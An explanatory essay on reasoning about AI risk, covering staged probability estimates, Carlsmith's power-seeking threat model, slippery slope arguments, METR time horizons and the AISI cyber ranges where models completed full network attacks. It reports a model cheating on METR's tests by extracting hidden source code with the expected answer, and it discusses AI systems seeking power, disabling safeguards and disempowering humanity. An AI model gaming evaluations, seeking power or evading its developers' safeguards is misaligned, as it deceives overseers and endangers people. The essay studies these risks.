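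The opposite error is to multiply many doubtful probabilities and trust the tiny result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the other two, his chance should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only even odds at the fifth.

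Yudkowsky identifies three problems with estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it (quoted in full in jefftk, 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*). People use the probability each step has today, when they should use its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look improbable.

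The first problem can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are in an all-out race. In a race, each of five steps has a probability of 0.9, and otherwise each has a probability of 0.3. Someone who estimates each step separately will give each a probability of 0.6 and get 0.08 for all five. The correct answer is 0.30, the average of 0.9^5 (0.59) and 0.3^5 (0.002). Each step that happens makes a race more likely, so the probability of the next step rises from 0.6 for the first to 0.75, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89 for the other four.

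This correction helps the critic less than it seems. In the example, the early steps are mostly signs that a race is under way, and a company would not end the race by refusing one of them. The probability of the slide is therefore much higher than 0.08, but refusing a step may still make little difference to it.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not estimate probabilities in stages. The blogger jefftk disagreed. Yudkowsky had cited jefftk's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example, but the estimate did calculate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had happened, and it considered only one route because the others seemed far less likely. Businesses also use the method routinely, and with fair success, to predict how many people will complete all the steps to a purchase. This is a good defense of the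 arithmetic, but businesses can count how many past visitors completed each step, and nobody has such counts for an AI catastrophe.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people who abandon the method and list alternative routes to disaster instead can make the reverse mistake and overestimate the risk. If ten independent routes each have a 5% probability of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the true probability for each is 1%, the chance is only about 10%.

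### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known staged estimate of danger from AI. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six claims about what will happen by 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true.

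| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
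| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith anticipated most of the objections. He warned that it is hard to imagine fully believing the earlier claims, that a longer list of claims tends to lower the estimate, and that his result is a lower bound, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for that possibility. He also redid the estimate with three claims and again got about 5%, but admitted this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. However, he noted that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong.

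The total changes a lot with the guesses for each claim, and Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate claims. Modest increases could produce that change, since raising the third and fifth claims from 40% to 57% doubles the total. A reader who now considers the first claim settled can replace its 65% with 100%, which gives about 8% if the other numbers stay the same.

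The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thought 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put the three claims of the shorter version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. Carlsmith had put them at 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. Both used the same three stages, so the number of stages cannot explain the gap. Most of it comes from the second claim, about how hard it is to build systems that would not seek power, and the third, about whether systems that do seek it would disempower humanity.

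Part of the dispute is about whether small gains in ability bring small gains in power. Soares argued that an AI system that is 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that airplanes at first flew only hundreds of feet and gradually improved, and that an almost successful design might already be useful. If Carlsmith is right, people are more likely to see serious but limited failures first and respond to them. He gave this as one reason for putting the fourth claim no higher than 65%.

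Other critics doubt that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to show that agents with many different goals would do so. These challenges weaken one line of support for Carlsmith's third and fourth claims, but not the whole case, because Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on the idealized models of rational agents common in this literature.

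Whichever total is right, it is the probability of a catastrophe given everything that people might do before 2070, not the amount by which a particular step changes that probability, so it can't be used in the decision rule as an argument against that step. The separate stages, however, can help in working out what a step would change. Suppose a law requiring better tests before deployment would lower the fourth probability from 65% to 55% and leave the others unchanged. The total would fall from 5.1% to 4.3%, so dropping the law would raise the probability of a catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points. This difference could not be calculated from a single overall guess of 5%.

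### What makes people accept such arguments

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed a Bayesian account of slippery slope arguments, which treats beliefs as probabilities that people revise as evidence comes in. On this account, a fallacy is an argument that weakly supports its conclusion, so two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength. A slippery slope argument recommends a decision, so its strength depends on how probable the bad outcome is if people take the first step and on how bad that outcome would be.

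Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested whether people judge the arguments in this way. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University each read four arguments, about identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, voluntary euthanasia, and mail for houses with vicious dogs. The researchers independently varied whether the feared outcome was probable or improbable and whether it was very bad or moderately bad. In one version of the euthanasia argument, doctors warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write, and the feared outcome was "medical murder". In the mildest version, most hospital patients were unconcerned, and the feared outcome was that some would feel their lives were less worthwhile.

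The students rated how convincing each argument was, from 0 to 10. Higher probability and greater severity each raised the ratings (p < .001 for both). Decision theory multiplies probability by severity, so it also predicts that each should strengthen the other's effect. The experiment found no significant interaction between them, and the researchers suspected that their sample was too small. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) found the effect of probability again and linked it to the way people extend categories to include similar cases.

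These experiments show that people respond to the right considerations, but not that they estimate them correctly. Jefferson's overview of slippery slope arguments in *Philosophy Compass* gives the example of campaigners who predicted that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage between species. To someone who considers both unnatural, the second may seem a short step from the first. Such people misjudge how others see the two cases, and a prediction about society depends on that. The students also did not have to consider what would happen if people refused the first step, so the experiment did not test whether they understood what difference taking it makes.

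In 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, Anderson and colleagues found that conservatives tend to rate slippery slope arguments as more logical than liberals do. Most of the arguments were not about politics. In one, for example, eating a single cookie leads to gaining 15 pounds. The link was consistent but modest, with an average correlation of 0.24 across the surveys, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Political extremity made no reliable difference.

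The researchers attribute the link partly to intuitive thinking. In one study they told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. The average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. The fall seemed larger among conservatives, but not by a statistically significant amount. None of the arguments concerned AI. People use slippery slope arguments both to raise alarm about AI and to oppose regulating it, so the results are a poor guide to who will accept which argument. Most of the arguments in the study were also weak, and it does not show whether careful thought would lower people's opinion of a strong one.

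### If later generations will approve

Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, sharpens Rizzo and Whitman's presentism objection, which is that the people who take the final step may want its outcome. Douglas supposes that if we adopt a mild practice now, our descendants will adopt a more extreme one. They will probably do so because they sincerely believe they should. They will also be better informed than we are, because they will have lived with the mild practice and heard more arguments about both. We usually give some weight to what better-informed people think, so the critic's prediction that our descendants will adopt the extreme practice is some evidence that the practice is good.

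Douglas gives the example of an American preacher who opposed freeing slaves because Black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. Black men did later hold these offices, and the change the preacher had feared was progress.

Douglas recognizes two limits to this objection. It has little force when the final step is plainly wrong, such as killing patients against their will, and it fails when the first step corrupts people's judgment, as addiction does. Jefferson adds a third limit: many critics fear people who already have other values, rather than a change of mind on their own side. Volokh replies to the automaton objection in a similar way.

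The objection doesn't apply to many AI catastrophes, because nobody would choose them. If an AI system disables safeguards that its developers wanted to keep, it does so without anyone's approval. The objection is stronger against someone who fears that people will come to let AI systems decide medical treatment or criminal sentences. Those people will have years of results to judge by, which we lack. Their approval should count for less if they have lost the skill to check the decisions, or if the same AI systems have shaped their opinions, but anyone who predicts this has to give evidence for it.

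### Should people avoid such arguments?

LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, accepts that some slippery slope arguments are good but thinks people should avoid them in moral and political debate. They are often vague, they persuade people even when details are missing, and opponents of change have used them against racial equality, women's rights, public education and the forty-hour week. LaFollette also argues that anyone with evidence that one step leads to another doesn't need a slippery slope argument. A counselor who tells an alcoholic not to have even one drink, for example, can point to the times when one drink led to a relapse. Without such evidence, the argument only plays on fear.

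The dilemma's point about evidence is correct, but the slippery slope form is still useful. Evidence about single links, such as how often companies extend a permission once they have granted it, is not enough to decide what to do about the first step. Someone has to combine it into a probability for the whole chain and compare that with what would happen if that step were not taken. LaFollette would prefer to call the result a causal argument or a risk assessment, but it would still have the same premises.

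Another version of the objection is itself a slippery slope argument. The philosopher David Enoch stated it in the title of a 2001 article, *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope*. The worry is that using good arguments of this kind leads people to use bad ones. Anyone who accepts this has accepted at least one slippery slope argument. That reply is not decisive, because a person could consistently accept one last argument as a reason to give up the rest.

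A better reply is to ask for evidence that the first step would lead to the last. Fumagalli, in *Slipping on slippery slope arguments* (2020), argues that calls for a general ban on slippery slope arguments do not withstand scrutiny, and that people should judge each argument by the mechanism it relies on. The experiments by Corner and colleagues support this, because the students distinguished probable slopes from improbable ones. LaFollette's history is still a good reason to ask for the missing steps, especially when the conclusion favors the status quo.

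### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The decision rule multiplies a probability by a loss, so a large enough loss can outweigh any benefit. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, then raising its probability by one in a million has an expected cost of $1 billion. Almost any action might conceivably lead to disaster, so the rule could seem to forbid everything. LaFollette calls arguments of this type "apocalyptic" slippery slopes and mentions nuclear power, recombinant DNA research and cloning as past targets.

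A possible harm is a reason to refuse a step only if the step makes the harm more likely. LaFollette imagines someone who opposes educating the poor because it could lead to a nuclear meltdown. Nobody has any evidence for such a link, and it is just as easy to imagine that a country with fewer educated people would run its reactors worse. The best estimate of how much education raises the risk of a meltdown is therefore zero or less, and multiplying that by a vast loss gives no reason to oppose it. Refusing a step can have terrible consequences too. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may become more dependent on fossil fuels.

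This does not settle every case involving a small probability. Carlsmith's figures are in whole percentage points, and he gives reasons for each, so nobody can dismiss them as tiny. But one company's decision about one permission might change the probability of a global catastrophe by one in ten million, while the estimate could easily be off by one in a million in either direction. In that case, nobody knows whether granting the permission raises or lowers the risk, and the rule is no help in deciding on that permission alone. People can still apply the rule to a policy for all companies, such as one on whether agents may approve their own experiments, because the policy's effect may be large enough to estimate even if no single company's share of it is.

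## Long tasks: how small gains per step turn failure into success

The multiplication that makes a long slide improbable also makes long tasks hard for AI systems. Suppose that a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, its step accuracy, and that a single wrong step ruins the whole task. The system then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Its 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to one half:

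p^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a step accuracy of 0.99, the horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 61% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% | 61% |

On the 500-step task, a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step takes the system from almost certain failure to success in three runs out of five. A test of single steps might not reveal much of this gain. A system with a step accuracy of 0.995 answers 100 separate one-step questions without error 61% of the time, and one with 0.999 does so 90% of the time. A tester who tried both would record two perfect scores more often than not. The reassurance argument fails here because a new model can look the same as the last one on short questions and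 still succeed at long tasks that the last one failed.

The gain from 0.99 to 0.999 is small in percentage points, but it cuts errors tenfold, from one in a hundred steps to one in a thousand. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, "only slightly more capable" has no clear meaning until somebody says what they are measuring. For long tasks, the error rate is a better measure than the percentage of correct answers.

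This arithmetic is not a driver in Walton's sense, because it doesn't push anyone to take the next step. Companies improve their models for other reasons. The formula explains how they could pass a dangerous point without noticing, because each improvement would look minor on the tests they use.

The horizon also depends on how much reliability someone needs. A system with a step accuracy of 0.999 has a 50% horizon of 693 steps but a 99% horizon of only 10. A company automating its payroll cares about the shorter horizon, while a criminal may need only one success. If each attempt has an 8% chance, 20 independent attempts have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. A system can therefore be dangerous well before it is reliable enough for ordinary business, unless failed attempts have consequences for the criminal, such as alerting the victim.

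### An experiment with running sums

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to explain why AI progress can look slower than it is. To keep doubling a horizon of 69 steps, a developer has to raise step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995, then to 0.9975, then to 0.99875. Each gain is half the previous one, so anyone who looks only at short tests will think progress is running out, even though the length of the tasks the model can finish is growing exponentially.

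The researchers then tested language models on a long task that requires no planning and almost no knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

Seven openly available models took this test, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 0.99, its chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

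The models fell short because they became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns, which a model reads as it works, so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put into the record, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Accuracy also fell when the record had no errors, so the length of the task was part of the cause. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were mostly unaffected by length, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained errors. Errors may lead to more errors because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another.

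Written reasoning removed this effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, they were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were mostly wrong or all correct. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also helped models do more steps in a single turn. The researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest sum that each model could get right at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer directly managed at most about six words. The table shows the results for four leading reasoning models as of September 2025. Its last column uses the formula to find the constant step accuracy that would produce these results.

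| Model | Longest sum at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.814% |

The implied accuracies per step are all within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but GPT-5 could handle sums 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that a tiny difference per step can become a large difference over a whole task. Still, adding up numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

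Newer models depend less on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without it. The model's 50% horizon, the human working time of tasks it completes half the time, was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although many of the tasks were too easy to measure it well. The testers had earlier forecast a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

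### Why real tasks are different

The running sums contradict the formula's assumption that step accuracy stays constant. The formula also assumes, often wrongly, that a system never repairs its mistakes. When a programmer's first attempt fails, the error message usually helps with the second. Suppose an agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an unfixed error, so its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. This works only for mistakes that can be undone, which excludes one like setting off an alarm during a burglary.

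A third assumption is that successes and failures at different steps are independent, like coin tosses. METR's measurements give good reason to doubt this. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, not by the number of steps. It hires skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of experience, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

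METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. At the time, METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If long tasks were chains of equally hard steps, the results would be much more mixed. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have about an even chance on every two-hour task, so it would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64, and fail in all six on only one in 64.

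GPT-5 probably failed some tasks on every attempt because it lacked an ability they required, not because of bad luck, so more attempts would not have helped. A later model with that ability could succeed every time. Averaged across hundreds of tasks, such jumps produce a smooth trend, but performance on any particular task, including a dangerous one, could still change abruptly.

### How fast METR's horizon has grown

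METR uses human working time as a fixed baseline for comparing models. In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The horizon grows about sevenfold in a year at the 131-day rate and less than fivefold at the 165-day rate.

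Some of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR considers the new tasks better but acknowledges that their mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

The measurements are least certain for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it put at eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's own staff warned people not to read too much into the latest figures. Despite this uncertainty, forecasts could still be too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon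 at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, already thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but can't tell how long it is.

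OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating in its usual tests than it had found in any other public model under the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

METR has since found a way to measure longer horizons. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

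The same update found much less progress on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the trend from programming to work that no computer can check therefore requires separate evidence.

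### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden abilities before METR began to measure long tasks. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters got almost no simple arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. A dangerous ability could presumably appear just as suddenly.

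*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. Many tests gave credit only for an entirely correct answer. If an answer has ten digits and the accuracy for each digit rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of entirely correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. On a graph, this looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap.

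When the three researchers instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the model improved smoothly. When they used more problems, they found that the smaller models had been doing better than chance. In a widely used collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement.

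One could conclude that such jumps are unreal and that people need not fear them. If accuracy per digit rises steadily, a developer who tracks it can see the jump coming, and only those who used the wrong measure will be surprised. On this view, smooth underlying progress is good news for safety because it makes dangerous abilities predictable.

But testers do not always choose the scoring rule. A combination lock stays shut if someone gets only nine of ten digits right. When a harm requires the whole task, all-or-nothing scoring measures the harm correctly, and partial credit measures only how close the system has come to causing it. The jump in harm is then real even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. Soares's unfinished nanomachine is like the lock, while Carlsmith's early airplanes already did part of the job. Many harms fall between these two cases. For example, an intruder who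 fails to take over a network may still steal some files.

The jump can therefore be both real and predictable. But predicting it requires knowing beforehand which measure to track, how long the harmful task is, and whether it contains a step that no current system can do. Schaeffer and colleagues could choose their measures after seeing where the leaps were, while a company about to release a model has to choose before seeing them.

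The formula also limits how sudden a jump can be. For the success rate on a fixed task to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step must fall by a factor of about 22, or four to five doublings of the horizon. Even at one doubling every 3.6 months, this takes about 16 months. If the improvement came only from fewer errors per step, a developer who tested the full task every few months would see intermediate success rates along the way. A faster change would suggest that the system had acquired something it previously lacked, or that the horizon for that kind of task was growing much faster than usual.

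### Zero Energy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack on their own. It tests them on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5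 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending it.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness deliberately left for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute wanted to find out whether models could discover and exploit a way in that nobody had planted.

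On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was about 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

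The test had important limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so members of the public would not get the same results.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. AISI therefore could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection.
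- By mistake, AISI gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.
- Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A model has less to navigate, but also fewer possible ways in.
- GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

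The absence of defenders makes the test less realistic and also changes how much each mistake matters. In a network where nobody responds, a model can notice a failure and try again, so its mistakes do little to lower its chance of success. With an alert security team, a single mistake could end the attack, and the success rate could be much lower. However, AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

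Even with these limits, the change between models was fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and had rated Astra Critical by September 1. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 10% chance per run, reaching 78% would still take nearly a year under the formula, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The models' cyber ability may have grown faster than that, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have been closer to success than its score suggests. But the experiments and the homemade tools point to another explanation, that the Astra models didn't just perform the same steps with fewer errors but could also do a kind of work that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do well enough.

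### Did partial scores give warning?

On The Last Ones, AISI counted how many steps of the attack each model completed, so it could see models getting further before any of them finished. Anyone reading those counts in early 2026 had good reason to expect a complete success fairly soon.

The counts were less useful for estimating how often a model would finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one run in five, and one that averaged 22 would finish nearly half. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none of its ten runs, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished three of ten. Ten runs are too few to prove much, but the shortfall fits the idea that models get stuck at particular hard steps. AISI later saw an example in GLM-5.2, a model that is free to download, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model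 that stalls this way may need only one more ability to get much further, which its average score will not show.

Astra's improvement looked smaller on tests of separate skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while the scores for evading detection hardly changed (51% and 52%). Someone who saw only these scores would probably have expected a moderate improvement on Zero Energy, not a change from no successes to no failures. But a model that succeeds at each task 85% of the time would complete ten in a row only about one time in five, so the scores were compatible with a large difference over a long attack. The size of that difference couldn't be predicted from the scores, because 100%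 is the highest possible score. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, so its success on Zero Energy does not mean it can break into every well-protected network.

AISI's own shorter cyber tasks also became too easy to measure the newest models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete at 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

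The trend was a good reason to expect stronger models, but AISI could not use it to predict when a particular network would be breached. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote after the Zero Energy results that AISI had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. AISI had been studying these abilities closely since 2023, so other organizations are unlikely to do better by extrapolating from published scores.

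Testing the new model itself worked better. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level because the preliminary results were so strong, although it had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. It would have missed this if it had assumed that Astra was as safe as Sol. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber ability emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so OpenAI could also have missed it by testing only for skills that it had deliberately trained.

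Developers also can't wait for a release with a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower a few weeks after an earlier version had failed. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability do not always require a new release. This counts against OpenAI's exemption for incremental updates, because an update that looks incremental on short tests may let a model finish a long task.

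## Composition: when harmless parts make a dangerous whole

On AISI's cyber ranges, some models seemed to stall because they lacked a single ability, one that might look harmless when tested alone. Someone who argues that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe commits the fallacy of composition, the mistaken assumption that a whole must share the properties of its parts.

Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If every part of a machine is metal, so is the machine. Other properties don't carry over. A person can lift any brick in a wall, but not the wall. It can also be wrong to infer that a whole is dangerous because its parts are. Sodium and chlorine are both dangerous, but they combine to form table salt. Similarly, a model that would write malware for anyone can be part of a safe product if a filter reliably blocks the requests. Concluding from the product's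 safety that the model is safe without the filter would be the reverse mistake, which logicians call the fallacy of division.

Safe parts limit the danger of the whole if they cannot affect one another. If each of five parts has at most a 1% chance of causing an accident on its own, and the parts cannot combine to cause one, the chance of an accident is at most 5%. If the parts can interact, the sum of their separate risks is no longer an upper limit.

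A different mistake is to assume that a whole will work because all its parts exist. A person can have every part of an engine without being able to put it together. Critics of AI make this mistake if they list the skills that an attack requires, find that a model has each of them, and conclude that the model can carry out the attack.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a model has 100 separate skills. A tester can check each skill individually, but the skills also form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. At one minute per test, day and night, the triples would take 112 days and the groups of five 143 years. One more skill would add 100 untested pairs and 4,950 untested triples. This is another reason why a model only slightly more capable than the last safe one may not be safe.

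Most of these combinations are harmless, and testers can ignore pairs such as translating poetry and sorting spreadsheets. They can start from a particular harm and work out which skills it requires, which leaves far fewer combinations to check. But this method finds only harms that somebody has thought of.

In 2023 the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of why language models might combine skills that never appeared together in their training data. They treated each piece of text as drawing on a few skills chosen at random. Larger models make fewer errors in predicting text, and if texts do mix skills at random, these models should also make fewer errors on most combinations of skills, including many too rare to appear in the training data. Under the theory's assumptions, making a model about ten times larger doubles the number of skills it can combine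 at a given level of competence.

Arora, Goyal and others tested the idea that same year with Skill-Mix. The tester randomly picks a few skills from a list of about 100, such as metaphor or self-serving bias, and one of about 100 topics, then asks a model for a short text on that topic using all the skills. With five skills there are more than seven billion combinations, so a model can't have seen most of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while many other models of the time struggled with three. This was good early evidence that models can combine skills in new ways. But real texts don't mix skills at random, and fitting five skills into a few sentences is different from carrying out a plan in which each step depends on the one before.

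### Experiments on combining skills

Outsiders rarely know everything a commercial model was trained on, so a combination that looks new may be memorized. Researchers have therefore trained smaller models on tasks where they control which combinations appear in the training data. They mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely.

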